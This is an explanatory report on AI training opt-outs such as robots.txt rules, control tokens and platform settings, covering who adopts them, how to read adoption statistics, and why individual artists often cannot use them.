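# Who Uses AI Training Opt-Outs, and Who Is Left Out

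## What an AI training opt-out is, and the steps it has to survive

An AI training opt-out is a request that AI developers not train their models on a particular work when they would otherwise assume they are allowed to. Generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, learn from very large collections of text, pictures, sound and code, much of it from the open web. Writers, artists and publishers who object can add a line to a file on a website, tag a page, enter the work in a registry, change an account setting or send a letter. Some sell AI companies a licence instead.

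Copyright usually requires anyone who wants to copy a work to ask first. Under an opt-out system, silence counts as permission, and people who object have to act. In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee concerned with the long-term design of the internet, held a workshop on the subject. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) records participants' concern that anything people published before they had heard of large language models carries no preference, so developers may treat it as available. The law differs by country. In the European Union, an exception for text and data mining lets anyone with lawful access copy works for automated analysis, unless the rights holder has reserved that right.

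### How a work gets into training data

Most opt-outs address direct crawling. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically by following links. OpenAI runs one called GPTBot to gather training material, and other developers run their own.

Developers also use pages that others have crawled. Common Crawl, a non-profit that trains no models itself, publishes snapshots of the web that AI developers use very often, according to *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study of artists and AI crawlers. A website that blocks GPTBot but not Common Crawl's CCBot can therefore still end up in a training set. Old snapshots also remain available, and the study used some from as far back as October 2022. A rule that a site adds today does not affect pages already collected.

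Platforms already hold what their users upload or type, so they don't need a crawler to collect it. Users' protection for this material depends on the platform's terms and settings. For example, Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) announced a setting that lets people save their Search, Maps and Shopping history while keeping it out of AI training. The setting applies to account records, not to a photograph or an article that the same person has put on a website.

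Pirated collections are a fourth source. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the US federal judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. An opt-out that an author puts on an official website does not carry over to these copies. The last source is licensed feeds, which rights holders supply under contract. Condé Nast and Stack Exchange, for example, have such agreements with OpenAI.

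### Reading a robots.txt file

The commonest opt-out is a plain text file called robots.txt, which sits at the top level of a website, for instance at example.com/robots.txt. The Dutch software engineer Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994 to help site owners manage visits from crawlers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as a formal specification in 2022. A short file might look like this:

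```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first two lines name the crawlers that the next rules apply to. "Disallow: /" covers the whole site, since every address on it begins with a slash. "Allow: /press/" reopens one folder. Pages in that folder match both rules, and crawlers that follow the specification apply the longer match, so the press pages stay open to GPTBot and CCBot.

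The asterisk in the fifth line stands for every crawler that the file does not name elsewhere. The last line keeps those crawlers out of the drafts folder, but they may fetch everything else, because a page that no rule mentions is open. A training crawler that a company launches next month under a new name would therefore be allowed to fetch the whole site except the drafts.

A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. If the site's owner deleted "Disallow: /" from the first group, GPTBot could fetch even the drafts, which the asterisk group still closes to crawlers in general.

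*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022), the specification for robots.txt, says its rules "are not a form of access authorization". Crawlers can ignore the file, and the evidence on whether they follow it is mixed.

Site owners have had to learn each company's crawler names and keep the list up to date. Four companies have now agreed on a single shared name. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that they would honour it, and Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, submitted the draft that defines it. A site owner will write "User-agent: __usage_ai-training" and follow it with ordinary Disallow and Allow lines. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, that Google plans to start in early 2027, and that Anthropic has begun the work without naming a date. OpenAI's *Making it easier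 for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" alongside the existing controls. The line has no effect at any of the four until that company starts honouring it.

The draft has no official standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit one. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) expects that it may still become the usual method because of who has adopted it. She also notes that it has no matching way to state a preference about search.

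### Crawlers and control tokens

The effect of a robots.txt line depends on which crawler it names. OpenAI documents its crawlers by purpose, so its list is a convenient guide to the types.

GPTBot is a training crawler that collects pages that may go into training data. OAI-SearchBot is a search crawler that finds pages for ChatGPT's search results. Site owners can set separate rules for the two, so a newspaper can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's search answers. ChatGPT-User is an assistant crawler that visits pages in response to users' questions. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to those visits, since a user started them. Google also distinguishes its automatic crawlers from its "user-triggered fetchers". According to Google's *Changelog*, the company added a user-triggered fetcher named Google-Agent in March 2026, for AI agents that browse the web at a user's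 request.

These purposes can overlap. Liu and colleagues observe that a page fetched live for a chatbot user could still end up in a training set if the company later trains on its chat logs.

Some names in robots.txt are control tokens, which only state a preference and do not belong to any crawler. Liu and colleagues studied 24 AI-related names, three of which were control tokens: Google-Extended, Applebot-Extended and Webzio-Extended. According to Google's documentation, Google-Extended has no identifying string of its own in requests to a website. Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the page, and the token governs what Google does with it afterwards.

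This makes a control token harder to check than a rule against a crawler. If a site disallows GPTBot and GPTBot fetches a page anyway, the visit appears in the site's server log. The standards post *aipref update* points out that the log can't show whether a preference about later use was followed. The site also can't block Googlebot instead without leaving Google Search.

People can also be surprised by what a token covers. Google-Extended covers the training of Google's Gemini models. It also covers "grounding", the practice of feeding web pages to a model as it answers, in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. It does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI answers inside Google Search (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). The shared name that the four companies have adopted is also a control token, and at Google it will cover Gemini grounding too.

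### Kinds of opt-out

In a 2025 study of generative AI and copyright, the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) sorted technical opt-outs by what they attach to, according to a summary by the law firm D Young & Co. A location-based opt-out applies to a copy at one place, such as a web address. A work-based opt-out, which the study calls "asset-based", applies to the work itself, including every copy. Legal measures, such as a declaration by the rights holder, can cover a single work or a whole catalogue.

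| Opt-out | Who can set it | What it covers | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Site operator | Pages at that web address, for the crawlers and tokens in the file | Location |
| Page tags such as "noai" | Whoever edits the page's code, usually the site operator or host | That page at that address | Location |
| File metadata | Anyone who can edit the file before it goes online | Every copy that keeps its metadata | Work |
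| Registry entry | Creator or rights holder, depending on the registry | Any copy that a developer checks and matches to the entry | Work |
| Platform setting | Account holder, within the choices on offer | Material in that account on that platform | Location |
| Active blocking | Site operator, or a network service acting for the site | Visits from crawlers that the blocker recognises | Location |
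| Written reservation | Rights holder | The works, catalogue or website that the text names | Either |

Active blocking differs from the other six methods because the server, or a service such as Cloudflare that stands between the site and its visitors, refuses to send the page to a crawler it recognises. The other methods all depend on the recipient choosing to comply. A written reservation may be a letter, a public declaration, a licence term or a clause in a website's terms and conditions, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, citing the same study. The EUIPO compared the options on more than 17 criteria and considered none ideal, mainly because they have no means of enforcement.

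Work-based methods also have weaknesses, although they seem well suited to people whose work is copied from site to site. Websites routinely strip metadata from images to make pages load faster or to protect privacy, and plain text cannot hold metadata. Registries avoid this problem by storing a fingerprint of each work, a short code that a computer can recalculate from any copy. They work well in closed trades such as commercial music, but participants at the 2024 workshop doubted that they could work across the whole web.

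### Creator, rights holder and site operator

The "Who can set it" column lists different people, whom discussions of opt-outs often treat as one. The creator made the work. The rights holder owns the copyright, or enough of it to decide who may copy the work, and may be the creator, an employer, a publisher or an heir. The site operator controls the files and settings of the website where a copy sits, and may have no claim to the work.

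The law lets the rights holder reserve a work, but the site operator controls the most widely recognised technical means of doing so. Nottingham and Krishnan report the resulting complaint that, on a site with many contributors, such as a social network, the administrator may not let creators express their own preferences fully, or at all.

A developer also cannot tell from a robots.txt file whose preference it expresses. According to the April 2026 draft of the IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server. The August version, by Keller and Thomson (2026), calls whoever expresses a preference the "declaring party" and does not require that party to own anything.

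### The six steps

An opt-out protects someone only if all of the following hold.

1. They know of it. This is not a lesson to learn once, since companies add and retire controls. Sites that rely on Microsoft's older NoArchive and NoCache tags to refuse AI training will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to the new signal.
2. They control the place where it is set. Knowing the syntax of robots.txt is no use to someone whose host writes the file.
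3. They express it validly. A rule under the wrong crawler name does nothing, and a request that a crawler can read may still fall short of what the law requires.
4. Developers obey it. Outside active blocking this rests on the developer's choice, with whatever pressure law and reputation add.
5. It covers the copies. A rule on one site has no hold over a repost, an old archive snapshot or a pirated file.
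6. They can afford the consequences. Many search engine operators also train AI models, so a site that shuts out a crawler used for both purposes can lose readers.

If 80 percent of creators cleared each of the six steps, and clearing one had no bearing on clearing another, only about 26 percent would clear all six. In reality the steps are linked, because a company with a lawyer and a web developer will tend to clear several, while a person with neither will tend to fail several. The overall success rate for any single step is therefore a poor guide to who clears them all.

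### Four invented cases

The following people and organisations are invented. They differ mainly in how the roles of creator, rights holder and site operator fall.

- An illustrator lives on commissions. She owns the copyright in most of her pictures and shows them in a portfolio on a hosting service and on two social media accounts. Clients also put her pictures on their own sites. She is creator and rights holder, and operates none of the places where her work appears.
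- A novelist has signed a contract that gives a publisher the exclusive right to issue his books in print and electronic form. Who may refuse or license AI training depends on the wording of a contract that he signed before anyone thought of the question. The publisher and the booksellers run the websites that carry extracts, and a pirate library has the full text of his second novel.
- Two journalists run a local news site. They write nearly all of it, own what they write and can edit every file on the server, so the three roles coincide. They have no lawyer or developer, and most of their readers arrive through Google.
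- A national news group owns forty titles. Its journalists are employees and the group holds the copyright in their articles. It has its own lawyers and engineers, and AI companies answer its emails. Its articles also appear, under syndication agreements, on dozens of websites that it does not run.

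## Which websites opt out, and how to read the adoption figures

Robots.txt files are public, so researchers can download millions of them and count how many refuse AI crawlers. Researchers consistently find that very popular sites refuse more often than ordinary ones, but the published rates range from below 1 percent in a large set of German websites to roughly 75 percent in a sample of news publishers. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

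### Adoption by popularity

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites in the world. Their list comes from Google's Chrome browser, which collects statistics from users who agree to share them, and it covers 95 percent of the pages that Chrome users load. In September 2025 they fetched each site's robots.txt file and noted which crawlers it shut out completely. They report that 10.6 percent of the sites fully blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. The rate was 13.4 percent in the top 100,000 and 25.2 percent in the top thousand. Other crawlers fared differently across the whole million:

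| Crawler or token | Operator | Purpose | Sites that fully block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | 10.6% |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Public web archive | 9.5% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | 9.1% |
| Google-Extended | Google | Control token for Gemini | 8.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Assistant | 6.5% |
| Claude-Web | Anthropic | Assistant | 6.1% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | AI search | 6.0% |
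| Googlebot | Google | Web search | 4.0% |

Few sites that want visitors from Google Search would block Googlebot, so its 4.0 percent probably consists mostly of sites that block crawlers in general. That figure is a baseline for the other rows.

Liu and colleagues tracked the same sites over two years, so that changes in which sites were ranked would not be mistaken for changes in behaviour. They began with the 51,605 sites that appeared in the top 100,000 of Tranco, a public popularity ranking, every month from October 2022 to October 2024. They kept the 40,455 that had a robots.txt file in every Common Crawl snapshot, then counted those whose file named at least one of 24 AI crawlers and disallowed it from the whole site.

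After the first surge of blocking in late 2023, 12–14 percent of the 2,551 sites that stayed in the top 5,000 throughout were blocking AI crawlers, compared with 8–10 percent of the rest. Below the top 5,000, rank made little difference.

Even the 100,000th site on such a list has a large audience. HTTP Archive, which surveys millions of websites each month, comes closer to covering the web as a whole. Its *SEO* (2025) reports that 4.5 percent of desktop sites and 4.2 percent of mobile sites named GPTBot in robots.txt in 2025, up from 2.9 and 2.7 percent a year earlier. Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025), which uses the project's July 2025 data, found that almost 21 percent of the top thousand sites had a rule for GPTBot. Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) also found a gap between popular and smaller sites. In the five European countries it covers, sites on the Tranco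 list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. Only 0.7 percent of the German sites in that study opted out.

### How adoption grew

OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot in August 2023. Calvano counted almost 125,000 sites with a rule for it by the end of that month, and 578,000 by November.

The best-known record of that surge is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), in which Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three large training collections. They compared the domains' robots.txt files from April 2023 and April 2024. Over that year, restrictions on AI crawlers went from nearly absent to covering more than 5 percent of the text in the collections, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains.

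These are shares of text, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so a newspaper with a million articles counts for far more than a photographer's portfolio with forty captions. The audit also calculated rates by site, which Lawenda cites. It found restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text and on 3.4 percent of a random sample of domains.

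The audit by Longpre and colleagues forecast a continuing rise in opt-outs, but Liu and colleagues later found that growth among the largest sites had levelled off by October 2024 and partly reversed, in part because some publishers signed licensing deals. Across their whole sample, they saw a second, smaller rise after August 2024, when the EU's AI Act came into force, although the timing alone does not show that the law caused it.

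In *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues (2026) examined about four million domains. They found that robots.txt still dominates and that newer files for stating AI permissions are only beginning to appear, mainly on technology sites.

The latest figure is also the hardest to interpret. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) draws on Cloudflare Radar, which regularly scans robots.txt files. On 5 October 2026, 546 of 4,261 files (12.8 percent) disallowed GPTBot, and by 30 November the count was 959 of 4,468 (21.5 percent). The scan gained only 207 files, while the number disallowing GPTBot rose by 413, so the added files alone cannot explain the jump. SEOmator gives no cause. Thousands of site owners may have acted in those eight weeks, but a platform could also have changed a default, or Cloudflare could have changed which sites it scans. Until the cause is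 known, the jump is weak evidence that owners' wishes changed.

### Adoption by sector

Publishers block AI crawlers more often than online shops do. Among the top million websites in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, more than 14 percent of news and entertainment sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 9.0 percent of education sites and 4.0 percent of shops.

Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) shows a steeper contrast among 11,100 popular landing pages. It found that 64 percent of newspapers name at least one AI crawler in a Disallow rule, compared with 49 percent of publishing sites, 25 percent of music sites, 24 percent of visual art sites and 3 percent of restaurants. Zyte sells web-scraping tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

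Opt-outs have been counted most often among news sites. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that 48 percent of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) tracked blocking through May 2025, using sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news outlets for bias and accuracy. Among the outlets rated as reputable, the share that fully blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent in January 2024 and almost 60 percent in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share was still about 9 percent in May 2025.

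*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) puts the opt-out rate at just below 60 percent for the 500 news sites with the most traffic, and below 10 percent for the top retailers. These newer counts do not replace Fletcher's comparison between countries, because the rating service covers mainly English-language outlets. They also lean towards established titles, so a local news site run by two journalists may appear in none of them.

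Startups are a useful contrast because most want to be found. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) took a random sample of 600 software and finance companies from the public directory of Y Combinator, a US startup investor, and got a readable answer from 569 of their websites on 7 October 2026. Only 18 of the 569 (3.2 percent) blocked a training crawler, and three (0.5 percent) blocked an AI search crawler. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they fixed their counting rules before collecting the data, which limits how far that interest could have shaped the result.

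### How to check a figure

The denominator of an adoption rate may be all websites, only those with a robots.txt file, or only the files that mention a particular crawler, and the choice can change the result greatly. In late 2023, Dinzinger and colleagues collected 42 million robots.txt files for *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024). About 653,800 of them blocked Google-Extended, which was 99.9 percent of the files that mentioned it but 1.6 percent of all the files.

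Adoption figures also depend on which list of sites is used as the denominator. The scraping-tool company Thunderbit points out that Tranco's top 10,000 includes domains that only run internet infrastructure and have no web page to protect. Lists built from Common Crawl tend to miss sites that block its crawler, as Lawenda shows.

A rule that names a crawler may allow it rather than block it. In 2023, almost every file that mentioned Google-Extended disallowed it. But among Mehri and colleagues' startups, 98 files named GPTBot and only 11 sites blocked it from any of the six pages tested. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that, in Cloudflare's data, GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often disallow by name and also most often allow by name. HTTP Archive's 4.5 percent counts mentions, so the share of sites that block GPTBot by name must be lower.

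Wildcard rules, written under an asterisk, can inflate adoption figures. Zyte reports that "nearly 4 in 10" sites effectively block AI crawlers, but that total combines the 12.7 percent of its sites that block them by name with another 27.2 percent that have a wildcard rule. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 2 percent of the popular sites they studied used a wildcard to shut out all crawlers, and they left those sites out of their count because the owners had expressed no view on AI. Zyte's much larger share probably includes rules that close only part of a site, such as its login pages.

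Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 10.6 percent appears to include wildcard rules, though they do not say whether it does. In their sample, 64.1 percent of the files contained only wildcard rules. Of the rest, 19.9 percent appear to have named GPTBot, or about 7 percent of all files. That is too few to account for the 10.6 percent, but adding the 4.0 percent of sites that block even Googlebot gives about 11 percent, close to the reported rate.

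The sum works only if the denominator is the 55.6 percent of the million sites that had a robots.txt file. Across all million sites, the rate would be nearer 6 percent. Wildcards belong in an estimate of how much of the web is closed to training crawlers, but not in an estimate of how many owners decided to refuse AI.

Anyone counting opt-outs must also decide how to treat partial blocks. Calvano reproduces the rules of the video platform Vimeo, which allow GPTBot into only six sections of the site, including the blog and product pages. A count of only full blocks would leave Vimeo out, although it blocks GPTBot from the rest of the site.

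Adoption figures also depend on which crawlers and what period they cover. A count of sites that block "at least one AI crawler" may include some that block only AI search crawlers and allow training crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* reports that roughly 75 percent of its sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, which would include a publisher that blocked GPTBot for a year and then lifted the rule.

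Errors in reading robots.txt files can distort a count without being visible in the result. Liu and colleagues estimated that the software behind *Consent in Crisis* misread about 10 percent of files, and its developers have since corrected it. It is easy to misread a file that lists two crawlers on consecutive lines above a single rule. Software that applies the rule only to the second crawler will record the first as allowed. Some servers also return an ordinary web page at the robots.txt address, as 11 of the startups did.

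Finally, counts based on robots.txt can miss sites that block crawlers by refusing their requests. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each news site's home page under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Of the reputable sites, 486 (16.9 percent) refused both. About 250 of those had no robots.txt rule that fully barred either crawler, so a study of robots.txt files would have recorded them as open to Anthropic.

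### One group of news sites, several rates

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues reported that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers in May 2025. Four months later, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a blocking rate of 34.2 percent among 3,668 news outlets. Both teams used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The difference between the two figures does not necessarily mean that publishers rapidly gave up blocking.

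The first study's own data can produce several rates, depending on the rule for counting:

| Sites in the denominator | What counts as opting out | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable sites with a robots.txt file | Full block on any of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% |
| All reputable sites that were online | Full block on any of 63 AI crawlers | 57.8% |
| Reputable sites with a robots.txt file | Full block on GPTBot | 52.5% |
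| Reputable and misinformation sites with a file | Full block on GPTBot | about 46% |

The second rate divides the same 1,908 blocking sites by 3,299 sites instead of 3,179. The last rate pools the two groups. Blocks by 52.5 percent of the 3,179 reputable sites and 4.8 percent of the 493 misinformation sites add up to about 1,690 among 3,672 files.

Most of the remaining gap to 34.2 percent probably comes from outlets that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues left out. They compared outlets at the two ends of the scale, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also included outlets with a mixed record for accuracy, of which only 8.4 percent blocked GPTBot. Among outlets with high ratings for factual reporting, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a rate of 55.4 percent, close to the 52.5 percent in the third row. The two studies found similar rates for comparable outlets, and neither shows publishers abandoning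 their blocks.

### From large sites to large rights holders

Large rights holders may be better protected than ordinary creators, but the figures by rank don't establish that, because popularity measures visits to a site, not who owns the work on it. A block by a popular site can protect a single company or thousands of ordinary creators. Vimeo's rule against GPTBot, for example, covers an amateur's wedding film as well as a studio's trailer, and neither uploader had to write it. If a platform of that size leaves its pages open, its users' work stays open too, even if some of them strongly object.

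The mix of sites also changes with rank. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, adult sites make up 20.3 percent of the top thousand sites but only 3.7 percent of the top million, where shops are the largest category at 18.6 percent. The difference in blocking rates between ranks may therefore be partly due to the types of site at each rank. Shops alone explain little of it, since excluding them would raise the GPTBot blocking rate across the top million only from 10.6 to about 12 percent.

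Many small sites also have little reason to refuse crawlers. A restaurant gains if a chatbot knows its opening hours, and a startup's website mostly advertises its product. Some owners invite crawlers. Zyte found that 13 percent of real estate sites and 13 percent of travel sites explicitly allow at least one. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 79 sites expressly allowed GPTBot and placed no restriction on it. Some of these were shops, which may want chatbots to send them customers. Counting all such sites as unprotected would overstate the problem.

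A large publisher may leave an AI crawler unblocked because it has a deal with the company that runs it. The *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, have licensing agreements with OpenAI and allow its crawlers while blocking others.

Counting sites also gives extra weight to owners with many of them. Suppose a country has 100 news sites. The invented national group from the previous section owns 40, and 60 independent newsrooms own one each. The group blocks GPTBot on all its sites, and 15 of the independents block it on theirs. Then 55 percent of sites have opted out, but only 26 percent of owners (16 of 61) and 25 percent of independents. A survey of sites would show that most of them block GPTBot, even though three-quarters of the independent newsrooms do not.

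Better evidence would compare large and small owners who publish similar work, which even the news studies don't fully do. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested whether popularity explained the gap between reputable and misinformation sites. The two groups looked alike among roughly the 10,000 most popular sites but differed among less popular ones, so popularity alone could not explain the gap. They left the effects of an organisation's size and business model for later work.

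Lawenda found that the gap between ranked and unranked sites persisted after adjusting for country and platform, but his data do not measure owners' resources or wishes, and neither does any other count of robots.txt files. A missing rule looks the same whether the owner welcomes AI crawlers, has no opinion, has never heard of robots.txt or cannot edit the file. Only the last two are failures of the opt-out, and researchers have to ask owners to find out how common they are.

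## Whether individual creators know of the controls and can use them

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists about AI crawlers and checked 1,182 artists' websites for rules against these crawlers. Their results show three separate barriers. An artist may never have heard of robots.txt, may not know how to write the file, or may know how but have no file she can edit.

### Who had heard of robots.txt

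The researchers recruited participants through artists' social circles and professional networks, such as private Discord chat groups, and asked them to pass the survey on. They paid $15 an hour for a questionnaire that took about 12 minutes. After they removed careless and incomplete responses, 203 artists remained: 109 in North America (89 of them in the United States), 52 in Europe, 21 in Asia, 18 in South America, two in Africa and one in Oceania. Most were illustrators. About 87 percent earned money from their art, and 91 artists had done so for at least five years.

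Of the 203 artists, 119 (59 percent) had never heard of robots.txt. The artists also rated their understanding of several terms from 1 (none) to 5 (full). "Website" averaged 4.60. "Robots.txt" averaged 1.99, not far above the 1.56 for "nearest diffusion tree", a meaningless phrase that the researchers included to catch careless answers.

The 119 artists then read a short explanation, and 113 of them understood the basic idea. Of these artists, 75 percent said they were likely or very likely to use robots.txt in future. Other writers often report this as a figure for all artists. For example, *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use* (Hingle, 2026) opens with the claim that 75 percent of professional artists want to block AI crawlers. The mistake is easy to make because Liu and colleagues later refer loosely to "the 75% of artists". In their whole sample, 47 percent had already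 adopted robots.txt or were interested in doing so.

The explanation may also have increased the interest people reported. The researchers wrote it with help from ChatGPT, and it opened with the statement that "over 90% of artists don't realize they can use a simple tool". It then described robots.txt as an easy way for artists to protect their work, though with a warning that some companies ignore the file. The 75 percent therefore measures interest just after people had read a favourable description.

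### Knowing how, and having a file to edit

Few of the artists who already knew of robots.txt had used it.

| Artists | Number | Share of all 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 203 | 100% |
| Had heard of robots.txt | 84 | 41% |
| Had heard of it and ran a personal website | 38 | 19% |
| Had used robots.txt on that website | 11 | 5% |

The most common reason the 27 website owners gave for not using it was that they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file's contents. Another five could edit the file on their own site but also posted on platforms where they could not.

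A publicity campaign would therefore have helped only some of the artists. Of the 84 who had heard of robots.txt, 38 had their own website, but nine of those could not control its robots.txt file, which leaves 29. If the 119 who had never heard of robots.txt were as likely to have a website and control its file, about 35 percent of the whole sample could have used robots.txt once they knew about it. The other 65 percent would have had no website of their own or no control over its file, and better information would not have changed that. The estimate is rough because it rests on 38 people, but it shows why awareness and control need separate remedies.

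### What hosting services let artists change

To see what artists do in practice, Liu and colleagues collected the personal websites listed in the member directories of two US organisations, the Concept Art Association and the Animation Union. They identified each site's host from its internet address records, opened accounts with the eight most common hosts and looked for ways to change robots.txt.

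| Host | Share of sites | What the artist could change in robots.txt | Sites refusing AI crawlers there | Other obstacles to crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 20.7% | A switch for AI crawlers and one for search engines | 17% | None found |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | Nothing | 0% | Challenges all automated visitors |
| Wix, paid | 9.3% | The whole file | 0% | None found |
| Adobe Portfolio | 4.8% | Search engines only | 0% | None found |
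| Wix, free | 3.5% | Nothing | 0% | None found |
| Weebly | 3.1% | Search engines only | 0% | Refuses ClaudeBot and Bytespider |
| Shopify | 1.7% | Nothing | 0% | None found |
| Carbonmade | 1.5% | Nothing | 100%, set by the host | Challenges all automated visitors |

Squarespace had the simplest control, a single switch for AI crawlers, and 49 of its 293 users in the sample had turned it on. Paid Wix accounts gave the fullest control, but nobody had used it. The researchers tried to edit the file through their own paid account and found the interface confusing.

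Even the 49 had less protection than they may have thought. Squarespace told users that with the setting on, "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but the setting only added a rule against ten names to robots.txt. The list included GPTBot, CCBot, Google-Extended and two Anthropic names, but not ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, or ByteDance's Bytespider. An artist who understood the setting and turned it on could still have left these crawlers free to collect her work.

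Sites with a zero in the table could still block crawlers by other means. ArtStation and Carbonmade showed automated visitors a test like a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve but simple programs cannot. Weebly blocked two crawlers by name. About a quarter of the artists' sites were on ArtStation or Weebly, and none of those had a robots.txt rule against AI crawlers. An ArtStation user who had done nothing may have been better protected than a Squarespace user who had used the opt-out switch. However, the test does not record the artist's preference about training, so a developer who gets the picture elsewhere would not learn what the artist wanted.

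The hosts' own terms also varied. Adobe and ArtStation promised not to use their users' work to train generative AI or license it for that purpose. Wix's terms let it train its own AI tools on users' material, but only to maintain and improve its services.

Lawenda lists four ways a site owner can end up with an opt-out: choosing a platform, switching on a setting, copying a file or writing one. Most of the artists in the directories could only choose a platform, and few people choose a portfolio host based on its robots.txt.

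### How far use falls short of demand

The share of all these sites with any rule against AI crawlers can only be given as a range, because the published totals do not agree. Squarespace's 293 users make up 24.8 percent of 1,182 sites, but the paper's table gives 20.7 percent. According to the text, more than 78 percent of the artists used one of the eight hosts, but the shares in the table add up to 65 percent. Both discrepancies disappear if the table's percentages are out of about 1,415 sites. Then 293 is 20.7 percent, and the eight hosts' 65 percent is about 920 sites, which is 78 percent of 1,182. Liu and colleagues do not explain where a larger total would come from.

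The count of sites with a rule is less doubtful. The 49 Squarespace sites had one, as did all the Carbonmade sites, which number about 21 if the total is 1,415. Together they make about 70 sites, or 5.9 percent of 1,182 and 4.9 percent of 1,415. Artists chose the rule only on the 49 Squarespace sites, which are between 3.5 and 4.1 percent of the total.

This leaves out the artists who used smaller hosts, their own servers or social media pages, who make up 22 to 35 percent of the sample. The researchers did not report how many of them had a rule. If they refused AI crawlers as often as the Squarespace users, the total for all sites would rise to about 10 or 11 percent.

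Demand was much higher on any measure. Among surveyed artists, 47 percent used robots.txt or were interested in it, which is at least four times the highest of these estimates. For Squarespace, a better comparison is with how likely artists said they would be to turn on a blocking mechanism if their host offered one. Of those who answered, 93 percent chose "very likely", but only 17 percent of the Squarespace users had turned on the switch their host offered.

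Much of the shortfall on the eight hosts comes from artists' lack of control. Only Squarespace and paid Wix, which had 46 percent of the sites, let artists refuse AI crawlers, and about 12 percent of their artists had done so. About 8 percent of all sites on the eight hosts had a rule, counting Carbonmade's. If every artist on Squarespace and paid Wix had refused, nearly half of the sites would have had one. Artists on the rest would still have had no way to add a rule.

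These comparisons set one group's intentions against another group's behaviour. The researchers did not check whether the surveyed artists had used their own hosts' controls, and the directories list concept artists and animators, while the survey drew mostly illustrators. Both groups lean towards the United States and leave out most kinds of creative work. The survey also reached people through networks where AI was already being discussed, so artists in general may well know less about robots.txt and care less about AI training. Liu and colleagues note, however, that artists in Europe may know more about robots.txt because of the AI Act.

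### Why artists leave the controls unused

Not knowing about robots.txt is the best-documented reason artists don't use it, but it explains less about why Squarespace users don't use the site's AI setting. They can find a switch labelled "Artificial Intelligence Crawlers" without having heard of the file, but they have to open the settings page that contains it, and nobody asked the 293 users whether they had. If Squarespace showed the switch to a random half of its users, the difference in uptake would help distinguish those who had missed it from those who had decided against it.

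Poor design plays some part in how few people use these controls. None of the paid Wix users had edited their files, though about 20 would have if they had done so as often as Squarespace users turned on the switch. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the researchers also had trouble with the Wix interface, which supports the design explanation. Good design is not enough on its own, since 83 percent of Squarespace users had not turned on the switch.

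Among the artists who had not heard of robots.txt before the survey, 77 percent doubted that AI companies would respect it. One artist asked why a company that ignores copyright would obey "a polite notice on a website". Yet three-quarters of nearly the same group said they would probably use it, so at least about half must have held both views. Distrust may still have kept some artists from taking the time to set it up. It was also partly misplaced, because most of the large companies' training crawlers obeyed the file when the researchers tested them.

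The effort of opting out is harder to measure, and it grows with the number of places where the work appears. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that no rights holder can opt out every copy of a work or opt out of every AI system, and that keeping up with changing tools burdens individuals most. They work for Sony AI and propose their own system, which gives them a reason to stress the weaknesses of opting out.

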